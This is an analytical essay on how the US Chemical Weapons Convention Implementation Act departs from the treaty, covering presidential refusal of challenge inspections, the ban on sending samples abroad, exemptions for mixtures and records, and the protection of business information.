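1. Article IX provides that each member state "shall permit" a challenge inspection, and Part X requires access within 108 hours.
2. Only the Executive Council can call the inspection off, and only because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. A threat to the host's security is not one of these grounds.
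3. The host's right to protect secrets limits what the inspectors may see. It does not let the host turn the inspection away.
4. Section 307 lets the President do exactly that.
5. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot use its own law to justify breaking a treaty. The United States has signed the Vienna Convention without ratifying it, but governments widely accept this rule as customary international law, which binds them anyway.

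It follows that a President who used section 307 to turn away a challenge inspection would put the United States in breach.

A defender of the clause would do best to dispute the third step, because paragraph 41 gives the host a right to protect national security, and at a small site that might mean closing most of the buildings. But the right applies "under managed access", which assumes that the inspectors get some access. It covers only necessary measures, and the host must still address the suspicion by other means. Section 307 contains none of these limits. A President could comply with the treaty by closing one hangar and letting the inspectors look in from the door, but the US Act would also let him refuse the whole inspection.

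Smithson wrote in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (1998), an article in Issues in Science and Technology, that the clause "directly contradicts" the American duty to accept challenge inspections. A year later she wrote that it "negates" the duty. Her wording fairly describes what the clause permits but overstates its legal effect. The word "may" leaves a President free to obey the treaty, so the United States would breach it by refusing an inspection, not by passing the Act.

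### The defences of section 307

Some Clinton administration officials called the clause boilerplate and said it would guard against frivolous requests. Smithson replied that the treaty already deals with abuse. The Council can stop an abusive request and consider making the state that sent it pay some of the cost.

The officials had a point, because it is hard to get 31 votes in 12 hours to block an inspection. A government that wanted to see inside an American aircraft factory could write a request that was not obviously frivolous. But managed access is a better protection against that than refusal. Refusing a visit would probably protect few secrets that covering the equipment and logging off the computers would not, though a secret building layout might be one.

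A more serious defence relies on the clause's opening words, "consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons". Since *Murray v. The Charming Betsy* (1804), American courts have tried to read statutes so that they do not conflict with international law, so a court could read these words as allowing the President only the refusals that the treaty permits. But a refusal can be consistent with the objective and still break the treaty's rules. Keeping inspectors out of a site that holds no chemical weapons preserves none, but it denies other states their right under the treaty to check, which they have because they can't take the host's word for it. It is also unclear who would sue, since the owner would probably welcome the refusal.

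Other officials argued that the clause was harmless because no President would ever use it. Senator Pete Domenici, a New Mexico Republican, replied in May 1998 that if nobody intended to use the power, enacting it invited other countries to do the same, and that it "diminishes our capacity to catch cheaters". Smithson quotes his remarks from the Congressional Record. José Bustani, then Director-General of the OPCW, warned in the New York Times that restrictions on inspections would "seriously undermine" the treaty's implementation.

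Domenici had the stronger argument. A power that no President will use doesn't protect the United States, but other governments can still cite it. By 2001 Tucker was reporting that India and Russia had taken steps to copy the American exemptions. He considered the President's power to refuse inspections the most damaging exemption. Since he doubted that Congress would repeal them all, he suggested that President George W. Bush pledge not to use this one while in office. The United States could then request an inspection abroad without the accused state claiming the same right to refuse. The pledge would have given up little if no President was going to use the power anyway, but it would not have bound the next President.

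### Whether any state has requested one

No state appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection, so neither the American probable cause requirement nor the President's power to refuse has been tested in a real case. The fact that no President has used the power is therefore weak evidence that it is harmless.

The evidence is firmest for the early years. Tucker found that no member had requested a challenge inspection in the first four years, although the United States was publicly accusing Iran of keeping several thousand metric tons of chemical agents. He suggested that Washington may not have wanted to disclose its intelligence, or may have feared that Iran would demand an inspection in the United States in return. If he was right about the intelligence, the United States was protecting its sources, and a foreign government that did the same would find it hard to put its request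 before an American judge.

More recent OPCW papers discuss preparation for challenge inspections. OPCW (2025) reported on the Secretariat's readiness to conduct one, which review conferences in 2003 and 2008 had asked it to maintain. A 2026 OPCW submission to the United Nations also lists challenge inspections under operational readiness. These papers do not prove that no state has ever requested a challenge inspection. But a completed inspection would be hard to hide, since every member state receives the final report. A request that the Council blocked could be easier to hide, because the Director-General would have to tell only the states concerned.

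Governments with serious suspicions have recently used means other than challenge inspections. The Washington Post reported, based on videos, documents and text messages, that Sudan's authorities had a secret stock of chlorine weapons, had tested chlorine bombs and had drawn up a list of targets. In October 2026 the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* called on Sudan to finish its own investigation and share the findings. The following month the Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, said that the OPCW had offered Sudan technical help and that some states had asked Sudan for clarification under Article IX, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026).

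Russia has accused Ukraine of mass-producing toxic chemicals for use in the war, a charge that a challenge inspection of Ukrainian factories could test. In July 2025, Russia instead requested technical assistance, asking for an expert visit to look into an alleged incident in Donetsk. A Russian official said in Sputnik's *Russia Negotiating OPCW Expert Visit to Donbass for 6 Months* (2026) that Russia and the OPCW were still working out the legal and practical arrangements almost half a year later. A challenge inspection team would have had to be inside the site within 108 hours of landing.

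Tucker warned in 2001 that the longer states went without using challenge inspections, the more politically charged the first request would become, and the more proof other governments would expect from the state making it. If so, a state requesting a challenge inspection now would probably need a stronger case than the treaty requires, even if the inspected country's law requires no warrant.

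## The ban on sending samples abroad

A firm that makes something illegal can falsify its records much more easily than the contents of a waste pipe, so inspectors may need a chemical sample, and sometimes a well-equipped laboratory to identify it. The Convention lets inspectors send samples to laboratories in other countries. Section 304 of the US Act forbids this for any sample collected in the United States.

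### How the treaty handles a sample

Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (the Verification Annex) sets the general rules for sampling. Inspectors normally ask for a sample, and staff of the plant or the host government collect it while the inspectors watch. Inspectors may collect it themselves if the host has agreed in advance. The host may keep part of every sample or take a duplicate, so it can run its own tests if it later disputes a result.

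Samples should be analysed on site where possible. The inspectors may use approved equipment they have brought, or ask the host to do the analysis in front of them. If they think it necessary, they transfer samples to laboratories designated by the OPCW. The Director-General must choose at least two of these laboratories to analyse the samples.

The Director-General is also responsible for the chain of custody, meaning that the OPCW must be able to show who held a sample at every stage and that nobody tampered with it. Before leaving, the inspectors give the host a signed list of the samples they are taking, which the host countersigns. The samples are then exempt from customs duties, and the host must treat them as inviolable. The laboratories return whatever they do not use. The inspection report includes the laboratories' results and details of their equipment and methods.

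The Chemical Weapons Convention has separate rules for each type of plant, which override these general ones. At a Schedule 2 plant, it requires sampling to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals, and the host state cannot veto off-site analysis. At a Schedule 3 plant, sampling is optional, and samples may leave the site only if the inspectors have unresolved questions and the host state agrees. The same consent rule applies to plants that make other organic chemicals.

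The treaty allows a country to refuse to send samples abroad from Schedule 3 and other organic chemical plants, so the American ban, a refusal made in advance, does not break the treaty there. The ban conflicts with the treaty at Schedule 2 plants and in challenge inspections, where the general rule applies and the inspectors decide whether a sample has to go elsewhere.

### The American rule and its origin

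Section 304(f)(1), as it appears in the U.S. Code, forbids sending any sample to a laboratory outside US territory for analysis. It also lets the head of the national authority require a firm to provide samples in accordance with the Convention. The owner, or whoever is in charge of the premises, may decide whether the firm's staff, the inspectors or someone else present takes the sample.

The first two sentences fit the treaty well enough, but the third has no exceptions. It covers army depots as well as private plants, and the section gives the President no power to waive it, even to clear an American firm of a false suspicion. It also rules out sending samples to the OPCW's own laboratory, which is in the Netherlands.

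The ban applies only to samples, so an American laboratory could still send its readings to The Hague for other chemists to check. Those chemists might catch a mistake in the analysis, but they could not tell whether somebody had switched the sample.

The ban was a late addition to the Senate's conditions. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee printed an earlier list of 23 conditions with its April 1997 hearings, and none of them required samples to stay in the country. Condition 18 on that list was about terrorism. The list did call for an oversight office inside the OPCW to assess the designated laboratories every year, which would have been a milder response to distrust of those laboratories.

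The ban on sending samples abroad was condition 18 by the time of the vote on 24 April. Krepon and colleagues traced it mainly to a concession by White House staff. On 25 April, Clinton certified, as required, that no sample collected in the United States under the Convention would go to a foreign laboratory for analysis (President of the United States, *Certification with Respect to the Resolution of Advice and Consent to Ratification*, 1997). Nothing in the Convention guaranteed this, so he was in effect promising that the United States would not allow it. Congress wrote the ban into statute in 1998.

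### Why a firm might want the ban

Impurities and traces of a catalyst in a sample taken to check for chemical weapons may also show a competitor how a firm makes its product. The worry is easy to understand, since the laboratories listed in the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (23 March 2026) include two in China, two in Russia and one in Iran, and most of the others also belong to armed forces or defence agencies.

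The Director-General must protect the confidentiality of samples, but the annex gives neither the firm nor its government a say in which laboratories receive them. If a trade secret leaked from a military laboratory in another country, the firm would struggle to prove where the leak happened.

This is a good argument for some restriction, but not for such a broad one. Congress could have barred sending samples to laboratories in named countries and left the Director-General free to use laboratories in Finland, Switzerland or Singapore. That would still have departed from the treaty, but other governments would have had an independent test result.

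### An unidentified compound at a Schedule 2 plant

Suppose inspectors visit an American plant that makes a flame retardant from a Schedule 2 chemical, and they ask for a sample from a waste tank. Plant staff fill the vials while the inspectors watch, and the firm keeps a duplicate.

The inspectors test the sample with a portable gas chromatograph and mass spectrometer. The chromatograph sends the vaporised sample through a long, thin tube, and its compounds come out at different times. The spectrometer breaks each compound into charged fragments and measures their masses. Software then compares the pattern of fragments with a database of known compounds.

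One compound in the tank produces a clear pattern that matches nothing in the database. It could be a harmless by-product or a scheduled chemical missing from the database. Smithson reported in 1999 that the database was incomplete. The OPCW has had many years to expand it since, but some gaps are likely to remain because the Convention lists certain nerve agents as whole families with a very large number of possible members.

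The plant manager says the compound is a by-product. The inspectors could ask the plant's own chemists to analyse it in front of them, but they would then depend on the firm they were checking.

Chemists at a designated laboratory can also work out the structure of a molecule that has no matching pattern, for example by using nuclear magnetic resonance to see how its atoms are connected. They can then check that structure against the schedules.

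#### Under the treaty

The head of the inspection team decides that a sample has to leave the site. The inspectors seal the vials and record them on a list, which the American representative countersigns. The Director-General then sends portions to laboratories in, for example, Finland and Switzerland.

If both laboratories identify an undeclared relative of sarin, the Director-General tells the Executive Council without delay. If both find a harmless by-product, independent chemists have cleared the firm. The laboratories need to work quickly because the inspectors' final report is due ten days after the inspection. The annex requires the Technical Secretariat to make sure they do, but sets no deadline for them.

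#### Under the US Act

The inspection proceeds in the same way until the sample vials are sealed. The vials may not leave the United States, so laboratories in Finland and Switzerland cannot analyze them. The Director-General can either use the two designated US laboratories or leave the compound unidentified. If it remains unidentified, the inspectors must record the unresolved question in their report, and the firm stays under suspicion.

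Other governments will probably believe American laboratories that report a nerve agent, since the United States would have no reason to invent evidence against itself. But a suspicious government may not believe them if they report a harmless by-product, so the ban does the most harm to an innocent firm that needs a credible result to clear its name.

At a Schedule 3 plant, the United States could refuse to release the sample vials even without an American statute, because the Chemical Weapons Convention would allow it.

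### Whether two American laboratories are enough

The best defence of the ban is that samples do not have to go abroad to reach designated laboratories. The OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains that a laboratory in any member state can apply. The March 2026 list has 29 of them in 24 countries, and two are American: a US Army laboratory that belongs to its Chemical Biological Center, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. (The OPCW designates laboratories separately for biomedical samples.)

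Both laboratories are in good standing. To receive real samples, a laboratory needs outside accreditation and three As, or two As and a B, in its last three OPCW proficiency tests. The OPCW gives the Army laboratory three As, and Livermore has a B from 2023 followed by two As. So the United States has two qualifying laboratories, exactly the number that the treaty requires for each sample.

This defence was weaker when Congress passed the Act, because the State Department did not pick Livermore as its candidate for a second American laboratory until 2000.

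This arrangement is also fragile. A laboratory that does badly in a test stops receiving samples until it recovers, and four of the 29 were suspended in March 2026. If either American laboratory were suspended, the United States would have only one left. The treaty would still require a second, but section 304 makes no exception for this case and would forbid sending samples to a laboratory abroad.

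Even with both laboratories working, the ban takes away the Director-General's choice of laboratories. Whether this puts the United States in breach of the treaty depends on which ones the Director-General picks. If he or she picks the two American laboratories, there is no conflict between the treaty and the statute. If he or she picks one in Sweden for a sample from a Schedule 2 plant, the statute requires the United States to refuse, although the annex gives it no right to do so.

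The United States would have a somewhat better legal defence for this ban than for a presidential refusal of a challenge inspection. The sampling rules are in an annex, and Article XXII allows reservations to annexes if they are compatible with the treaty's object and purpose. The United States could argue that a condition on where samples are analysed is compatible, as long as two approved laboratories still analyse them. Other members could answer that outside confirmation is the whole reason for sending a sample away.

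### Independence

Both American laboratories work for the US government. Smithson expected other governments to question whether an American analysis of an American sample was impartial, and pointed out that the United States would do the same if a suspected cheater tested its own samples.

The OPCW could reduce this problem by putting the samples in identical coded vials and adding some vials whose contents it already knew. A laboratory that reported every vial as clean would then expose itself as dishonest. A dishonest laboratory would be safer falsifying only the real sample, but it would have to know which vial held it. The method would work less well if the laboratory's government had kept a duplicate sample, as the treaty allows, because the laboratory could compare the vials with the duplicate.

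When the OPCW rehearsed its procedure for off-site analysis, a laboratory in Singapore prepared the samples, and laboratories in South Africa, Britain and the United States (Livermore) analysed them (OPCW 2003). The US Act does not stop Livermore from testing samples from other countries, so the United States can help with a kind of check on other countries that it does not allow on itself.

### Biden's warning

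Senator Biden had told his colleagues that the 1997 conditions were good for industry, but a year later he attacked the one that banned sending samples abroad. In a speech that Smithson quotes from the Congressional Record of May 1998, he said it "opens a huge loophole for countries that may violate" the treaty. He feared that a violator would exploit the American exemption to hide chemical weapons and then use them on US troops or civilians.

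The American ban gives a government that makes nerve agent in secret an excuse to hold back samples, even though such a government would be willing to do so without a precedent. The President's power to refuse inspections gives it a similar excuse. According to Smithson, two governments had already told the head of the OPCW that they would copy the ban.

The March 2026 list of designated laboratories makes Biden's argument stronger than it was in 1998. The American defence depends on having two such laboratories at home, and only China, India, Russia, South Korea and the United States have two on the list. One of India's has test grades too low to receive samples, so only four of the Convention's 193 members could adopt the American rule and still meet the treaty's requirement. In any other country, the same rule would prevent off-site analysis altogether.

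In Russia and China, a ban on sending samples abroad would leave the analysis to the government suspected of a violation. One of the two Russian laboratories belongs to the State Scientific Research Institute of Organic Chemistry and Technology, where Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents, according to its former employee Vil Mirzayanov. The United States would be unlikely to accept that institute's analysis of a sample from a Russian plant, but it would struggle to explain why Russia should accept Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's analysis of a sample from an American plant.

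### The mobile laboratory

Clinton administration officials suggested that the United States get around the ban by buying one or more mobile laboratories, of a type the Defense Department had developed, and donating them to the OPCW. Inspectors could then analyse difficult samples without taking them out of the country. They would use the laboratories in the United States and in countries that Washington suspected of having weapons programmes.

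Smithson thought this would fail, for several reasons:

- A mobile laboratory was not on the list of equipment that inspectors could bring to a site. To add it, the OPCW would need the consent of the Executive Council and of the conference of all member states.
- Many of those states had already voted to limit what the inspectors' existing instruments could do, so they were unlikely to approve a much more powerful one.
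- Any other country could turn the laboratory away as unapproved equipment.
- The OPCW had not accredited the laboratory, so other governments would not recognise its results.
- They would also doubt that an American laboratory could be impartial about an American sample.

Getting equipment approved is a decisive problem abroad but a less serious one in the United States. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows, but does not require, a host to exclude equipment that does not match the approved list. Inspectors may also ask to use non-OPCW equipment already at the site. If the Army parked a mobile laboratory at the plant, inspectors could use it with American permission.

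The objection about impartiality depends on who runs the laboratory. If the OPCW owned it and staffed it with its own chemists, the results would be more independent than those from Livermore, even though the United States had paid for the machine. Suspicious governments might still want to take the machine apart and inspect it before relying on it.

A bigger difficulty is that one mobile laboratory cannot replace two separate laboratories. The treaty requires two so that a mistake or a lie by one is likely to show up as a disagreement. A mobile laboratory would improve analysis at the site and might have identified the compound in the waste tank, but no other laboratory would have confirmed the result.

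### How often samples are taken

Sampling is uncommon. The OPCW's undated leaflet *Sampling and Analysis* gives a figure of 8 to 10 inspection missions a year, apparently those at which the OPCW takes and analyses samples. Some of these may not have been at industrial plants.

There appears to be no published case of an industrial sample going to a designated laboratory from any country, including the United States. The OPCW's scientific advisers expected these laboratories to receive samples mainly from challenge inspections and investigations of alleged chemical weapons use. Smithson had similarly predicted in Issues in Science and Technology that inspectors would rarely need off-site analysis, because they carry their own instruments, but that it might be crucial to finding out whether a country had cheated.

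The ban has therefore probably made little difference to routine inspections in the United States. It would matter much more in a challenge inspection, if a state ever requested one. If a judge granted a warrant for a suspect warehouse and the inspectors found a drum of liquid they could not identify, the accusing state would have to rely on two US government laboratories to analyze it.

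## What firms need not declare or show

Inspectors make routine visits only to plants that a government has declared. A law can therefore prevent these visits by exempting a plant's owner from reporting, without a refusal, a court hearing or a presidential decision. The US Act exempts some mixtures and waste products from reporting. At plants that do report, it keeps certain records from inspectors and lets the owner help decide in advance which areas and computers they may examine.

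### Mixtures

Many products contain small amounts of scheduled chemicals, and declaring them all would be a lot of work for little benefit. The Verification Annex therefore requires states to declare a mixture with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 chemical only when the chemical's total weight and the ease of recovering it from the mixture pose a risk to the Convention's purpose. A matching paragraph covers Schedule 3 chemicals. The annex does not define a low concentration, so the member states had to agree on figures later.

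The U.S. Congress set its own thresholds first, in October 1998. Section 402 exempts a substance from reporting and routine inspection if it contains less than 10 percent of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical. The percentage is measured by volume or by weight, whichever is lower, so a product that is 82 percent Schedule 3 chemical by weight but 78 percent by volume is exempt. The exemption does not cover challenge inspections.

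According to Smithson, US officials and industry representatives had informally agreed with other governments and the Technical Secretariat on a 30 percent cut-off. She called 80 percent a high concentration "by any reasonable assessment".

The chemical industry had not been the main source of demand for exceptions, but the Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999) records that some who commented on the draft regulations in 1999 wanted wider exemptions. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, had proposed a limit of 30 percent for processing and 10 percent for most other Schedule 2 activities. One respondent asked for 30 percent for all Schedule 2 activities because major foreign competitors already had that limit, and the bureau agreed.

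The bureau rejected most of the other requests. Four respondents wanted an exemption for mixtures of unscheduled organic chemicals and pointed out that firms could ignore a Schedule 3 chemical at a concentration of 79 percent but had to count a much less dangerous unscheduled one at any concentration. The bureau replied that the Convention does not specifically permit such an exemption. The bureau did exempt chemicals that arise in making food.

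### What the OPCW decided

The Conference of the States Parties, the meeting of all the OPCW's members, took 12 years to fill the gap in the annex. At first, in the OPCW's *Low Concentrations in Relation to Plant Site Declarations* (1997), it only told states to indicate which concentration limits they had applied, if any.

By July 1999 the conference was worried that differing national rules would lead to uneven declarations and inspections. The OPCW's *Guidelines for Provisions Regarding Scheduled Chemicals in Low Concentrations, Including in Mixtures* (1999) established that a state must declare a plant when both the amount of the chemical and its concentration exceed set limits. The conference set the concentration limit for most chemicals the following May. Under the OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low Concentration Limits for Declarations* (2000), states need not declare mixtures with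 30 percent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical or a Schedule 2B chemical (a precursor). The conference asked states to apply this limit by January 2002.

Limits for Schedule 2A took longer to set. The schedule lists three chemicals that are dangerous in themselves: amiton, PFIB and BZ. The OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2A and 2A\* Chemicals* (2009) exempt mixtures containing 1 percent or less of such a chemical from declaration. They also exempt mixtures containing up to 10 percent, but only if the plant handles less of the chemical in a year than the threshold for inspection.

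| Chemicals | OPCW guideline: no declaration needed | Lowest cut-off the US Act allows | Cut-off in US regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2A | At 1 percent or less, or at up to 10 percent for small yearly amounts | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| Schedule 2B | At 30 percent or less | 10 percent | 30 percent |
| Schedule 3 | At 30 percent or less | 80 percent | 80 percent |

The United States did not follow the 2009 decision until July 2023, when the Commerce Department cut its Schedule 2A limit from 30 to 10 percent, as the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2023) explains. Section 402 stopped the department from going lower. If a plant produces 1,300 kilograms of PFIB a year in a mixture that is 8 percent PFIB, the OPCW guideline calls for a declaration because the yearly amount is above 1,000 kilograms. Under US rules, the plant counts its PFIB as zero because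 the mixture is below the 10 percent limit.

The change probably made little practical difference. The department expected few or no new reports, because two of the chemicals are already under arms export controls and the third is a waste product of making fluorinated compounds.

To justify skipping public comment, the department wrote that the new rule carried out "a treaty obligation" as far as the US Act allowed. If the 2009 guidelines create an obligation for Schedule 2A, the 2000 guidelines should create one for Schedule 3, since the annex provides for both in the same way. The annex makes declarations depend on agreed guidelines, which would achieve little if each state could choose its own figure. This weakens one possible defense of the 80 percent limit, that the 2000 decision only requested states to act.

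In 1999 the Bureau of Export Administration said it would consider further Schedule 3 exemptions if the OPCW set a limit below 80 percent and Congress amended the Act to match. The OPCW set a lower limit less than five months later. The US limit was still 80 percent in July 2026, according to *Annual declaration requirements for plant sites that produce a Schedule 3 chemical* in the eCFR, the government's online text of its regulations.

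### A plant that makes triethanolamine

Triethanolamine is a Schedule 3 chemical used in cosmetics, detergents and cement. It is also a precursor of HN3, a nitrogen mustard. Under the Convention, a site has to declare a Schedule 3 chemical if a plant there makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year, and inspectors may visit if the declared plants make more than 200 tonnes.

Suppose a plant makes 1,000 tonnes a year of a product that is 50 percent triethanolamine by both weight and volume. Each year's output contains 500 tonnes of triethanolamine.

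| | With a 30 percent limit | With an 80 percent limit |
|---|---|---|
| Does the mixture count? | Yes, 50 is more than 30 | No, 50 is less than 80 |
| Triethanolamine that counts | 500 tonnes | 0 tonnes |
| Must the site declare it (over 30 tonnes)? | Yes | No |
| Is the site open to routine inspection for it (over 200 tonnes)? | Yes | No |

The site is well above both tonnage thresholds under the OPCW guideline, but it has no triethanolamine to declare in the United States. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention sets the concentration threshold for Schedule 3 chemicals at 30 percent, so the site would have to declare its triethanolamine in India.

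Even if a plant made ten times as much, the United States would still count its 5,000 tonnes of triethanolamine as zero. This fits badly with the annex, whose test includes the chemical's total weight.

If the plant purified its triethanolamine to 95 percent before diluting it, however, it would have to report the purified chemical, because US rules treat purification as part of production. The Bureau of Export Administration described the exempt chemicals as those "not isolated above 80% purity".

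If the other half of the product is water, the plant may not have to report at all. But the reaction that makes triethanolamine also makes two related chemicals that are on no schedule. If the other half is 500 tonnes of those, the plant would have to file a separate declaration, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires from a site that makes more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals by synthesis. Inspectors might then visit the plant anyway, but they would not learn about the triethanolamine from its declaration.

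The exemption also does not remove export controls. According to the eCFR, the 80 percent rule applies only to reporting, so a firm that sells its mixture to a country outside the Convention may still need a licence or a certificate of the buyer's intended use. The US government could therefore know about sales from a plant it does not declare to the OPCW.

### How many plants the threshold removed

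There appears to be no published estimate of how many American facilities the exemption covers. Tucker wrote in 2001 that it "sharply limits" the number open to declaration and routine inspection, but neither Tucker nor Smithson gave a figure. The government would struggle to count the exempt facilities, because firms below the limit do not have to declare themselves.

The exemption may not benefit many firms. Schedule 3 plant declarations cover only production, so a shampoo maker that buys triethanolamine and blends it need not declare its plant under either limit. Firms that purify the chemical before selling it gain nothing from the exemption. Only producers whose output never reaches 80 percent concentration can benefit, and some of these must still declare their sites for unscheduled chemicals.

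Smithson also worried about what would happen if other countries copied the figure. She argued that Iraq and the Soviet Union had used commercial industry as cover for weapons programmes, although her examples were biological. A government that wanted to cheat could lie in its declaration, so the 80 percent rule, like the ban on exporting samples, would mainly give it an excuse.

### By-products in waste

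Section 403 exempts an unscheduled organic chemical if it is a coincidental by-product, the plant does not isolate or capture it for use or sale, and it leaves through a waste stream such as a chimney, an incinerator or a wastewater system.

This exemption is sensible because without it, a firm might have to measure every organic compound in its waste water to find out whether the total passed 200 tonnes. A firm loses the exemption if it starts to recover and sell a by-product, which is reasonable because the by-product is then a product. The firm makes the first judgement about what is coincidental, but it would gain little by cheating because these are the least dangerous chemicals that the Convention requires anyone to report.

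Section 403 does not cover scheduled chemicals, but for Schedule 1, a Bureau of Export Administration regulation lets a firm treat an unavoidable by-product or impurity as zero if its concentration is below 0.5 percent. The bureau reasoned that counting such traces would extend the rules to industries that did not make Schedule 1 chemicals on purpose. It saw no need for another exemption for Schedule 3 waste, because the 80 percent limit already excluded most of it.

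### Records that stay closed

At a plant that does report, section 304(e) starts from a broad rule. Unless a warrant or facility agreement provides otherwise, inspectors may examine everything on the premises that bears on whether the site has complied with the Convention, including records, controls and vehicles. The Act then closes eight categories "unless required by the Convention":

- financial data
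- sales and marketing data, except shipment data
- pricing data
- personnel data
- research data
- patent data
- data that the firm keeps to comply with environmental or workplace safety rules
- people and vehicles entering the site, and people and private cars leaving it

Because of the qualifier, the list should not put the United States in breach, since the exception does not apply to records that the Convention entitles inspectors to see. But the list means that inspectors who want a research file must point to a treaty provision that requires access, whereas for an ordinary record they only have to show that it relates to compliance.

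How much this matters depends on the plant. At a Schedule 2 site, the Verification Annex gives inspectors access to records, as appropriate, to check that nobody has diverted the declared chemical. If the shipment records did not account for all of it, inspectors could argue that the Convention also required access to the sales ledger. At a Schedule 3 site, inspectors see records only if they and the host state agree that this would help. The Convention therefore requires so little there that the closed categories stay closed. The Act makes no exception for an owner who is willing to open them, though it seems unlikely that anyone would object.

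Inspectors would have little use for some of the data that firms may withhold. They need to know where a chemical went, which shipment data can show, but they rarely need its price. Patents are public anyway. The rule on private cars repeats an exemption in the treaty's procedure for challenge inspections.

The environmental and safety records could be more useful. They might show emissions of an undeclared chemical, and they would be harder to falsify because another agency also checks them. Congress seems to have wanted to keep treaty inspections from becoming environmental ones, since section 303 also bars staff of the Environmental Protection Agency and the workplace safety agency from accompanying the inspectors.

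The Act does not name anyone to decide what the Convention requires. In a similar dispute in 1999, a respondent wanted a plant's representative to be allowed to cover equipment without the government's agreement. The Bureau of Export Administration left the decision to the government officials who escort the inspectors, because the Convention gives the right to cover equipment to the state. By the same reasoning, those officials would probably decide which records to open, unless a judge had already listed the records in a warrant.

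### Facility agreements

The United States and the OPCW can settle much of this before an inspection in a facility agreement. Section 302 requires each agreement to list which areas, equipment, computers, records, data and samples are open to inspection and which are not. The agreement must also set out how the owner receives notice and how long inspections last.

At a plant that handles flame retardants made from a Schedule 2 chemical, for example, an agreement might let inspectors see the reactor hall, production logs, shipping records and waste tank, but not the research laboratory or the computer that holds customers' prices. Both the inspectors and the plant manager would then know what the inspectors could ask to see.

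For Schedule 2 sites, the US government must conclude an agreement unless the owner and the Technical Secretariat both consider it unnecessary. For Schedule 3 and other organic chemical sites, it must do so only if the owner asks. In both cases the Convention leaves the choice to the state, and the US Act passes it to the firm. The owner may also help prepare for the negotiations and, as far as practicable, observe them.

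This gives firms a lot of influence over the list, but the OPCW also has to sign it and can insist on access to a building it considers important. The greater risk is that the list goes out of date. If the plant later installs a new reactor in a building that the agreement closed to inspectors, they have to negotiate again or leave without seeing the reactor. An agreement also cannot prevent every dispute. Tucker reports that American officials and the OPCW have disagreed even about where a plant site ends.

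## Protection of business information and liability for leaks

A firm that declares a plant or admits inspectors has to trust others to protect what they learn. The US Act makes it a crime for officials to leak a firm's secrets, lets the firm sue the government over a leak by an inspector, and provides for sanctions on foreigners who cause or encourage such a leak. Most of these rules apply only once the OPCW has the information, so they do little to narrow an inspection.

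### What counts as confidential

Section 103(g), as the U.S. Code prints it, begins with an ordinary test. It covers trade secrets, and commercial or financial information that is "privileged and confidential". It then gives examples so broad that they take in most of what a firm declares:

- any chemical structure
- any plant design process, technology or operating method
- anything about operations that identifies the type or quantity of chemicals used, processed or produced
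- any commercial sale, shipment or use of a chemical
- the eight kinds of data that section 304 closes to inspectors unless the Convention requires them

It is unclear whether information on this list must also be secret to count. A court would probably rely on the opening words to exclude the structure of phosgene, which is in chemistry textbooks. A plant's yearly output of phosgene would almost certainly count.

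The U.S. Senate used a narrower definition in condition 16, which includes the general test but no list of examples. A leak could therefore lead to sanctions under the Act without triggering the cut in OPCW funding that the condition requires.

### From the plant to The Hague

A firm might make a flame retardant from a Schedule 2 chemical, using a catalyst that no competitor knows about. Under the rules proposed in the Federal Register in July 1999, the firm would file its declaration with the Commerce Department. Commerce would check it, add the figures to the national totals and pass the declaration to the State Department, which would send it to the OPCW. The declaration covers what the plant makes and how much, so the catalyst would probably come up only during an inspection. If the firm only imported or exported the chemical, Commerce would add its figures to the national totals, but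 the government would not send the details of its site to the OPCW.

A competitor might try to get the declaration through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. Section 404 of the US Act requires officials to refuse requests for confidential business information, with several exceptions.

The first exception is for the OPCW and the other member states, which receive whatever the Convention entitles them to. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) repeats that the government "will disclose" this information, and section 404 gives the firm no chance to object. Once the information reaches The Hague, the OPCW's own confidentiality rules apply.

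A congressional committee with jurisdiction can also get the information if its chairman or senior minority member asks for it in writing. The committee's members and staff may not pass the information on unless another law requires or allows them to.

The exception for law enforcement is broad. Officials must share the information with other federal agencies for use in enforcing the US Act "or any other law", which includes tax and pollution laws. If the information becomes evidence in a case, officials must keep it as confidential as they can without harming the case.

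Finally, the government must disclose information when it decides that disclosure is in the national interest. Officials might, for example, want to publish a firm's sales records to show that a foreign customer had diverted chemicals to a weapons programme. Clinton's executive order of June 1999 leaves this decision to the State Department, in coordination with Defense, Justice, Commerce and Energy. The firm normally gets 30 days' notice, and a hearing if it objects. The department must announce its decision at least ten days before the disclosure, which might give the firm time to go to court. However, officials can skip the notice if it would conflict with national security or law enforcement needs, and the firm might then not learn of the disclosure until the information is public.

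A current or former official who knowingly and wilfully leaks protected information faces a fine, up to five years in prison, or both, and may forfeit property. This section does not make careless leaks a crime.

Section 404 extends the same rules to the OPCW's staff, but prosecutors would first need the Director-General to waive the immunity from American courts that Condition 16 assumes these employees have.

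### Who accompanies the inspectors

Section 303 requires an FBI agent to accompany every inspection team but bars staff of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the workplace safety agency. The Commerce Department leads the escort at the industrial sites it regulates.

The FBI agent is there mainly to protect against foreign spies. An inspector secretly working for an intelligence service could photograph equipment or approach staff during a visit, and the agent might notice. Excluding the two regulators protects the firm from its own government, since the EPA could otherwise look for pollution offences without getting its own warrant.

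This second protection keeps environmental inspectors off the site, but nothing in section 303 stops the FBI agent or a Commerce official who sees a leaking drum from telling the EPA. If the drum appears in information that the government acquires under the Act, the exception for law enforcement requires officials to share that information when the EPA needs it for a case.

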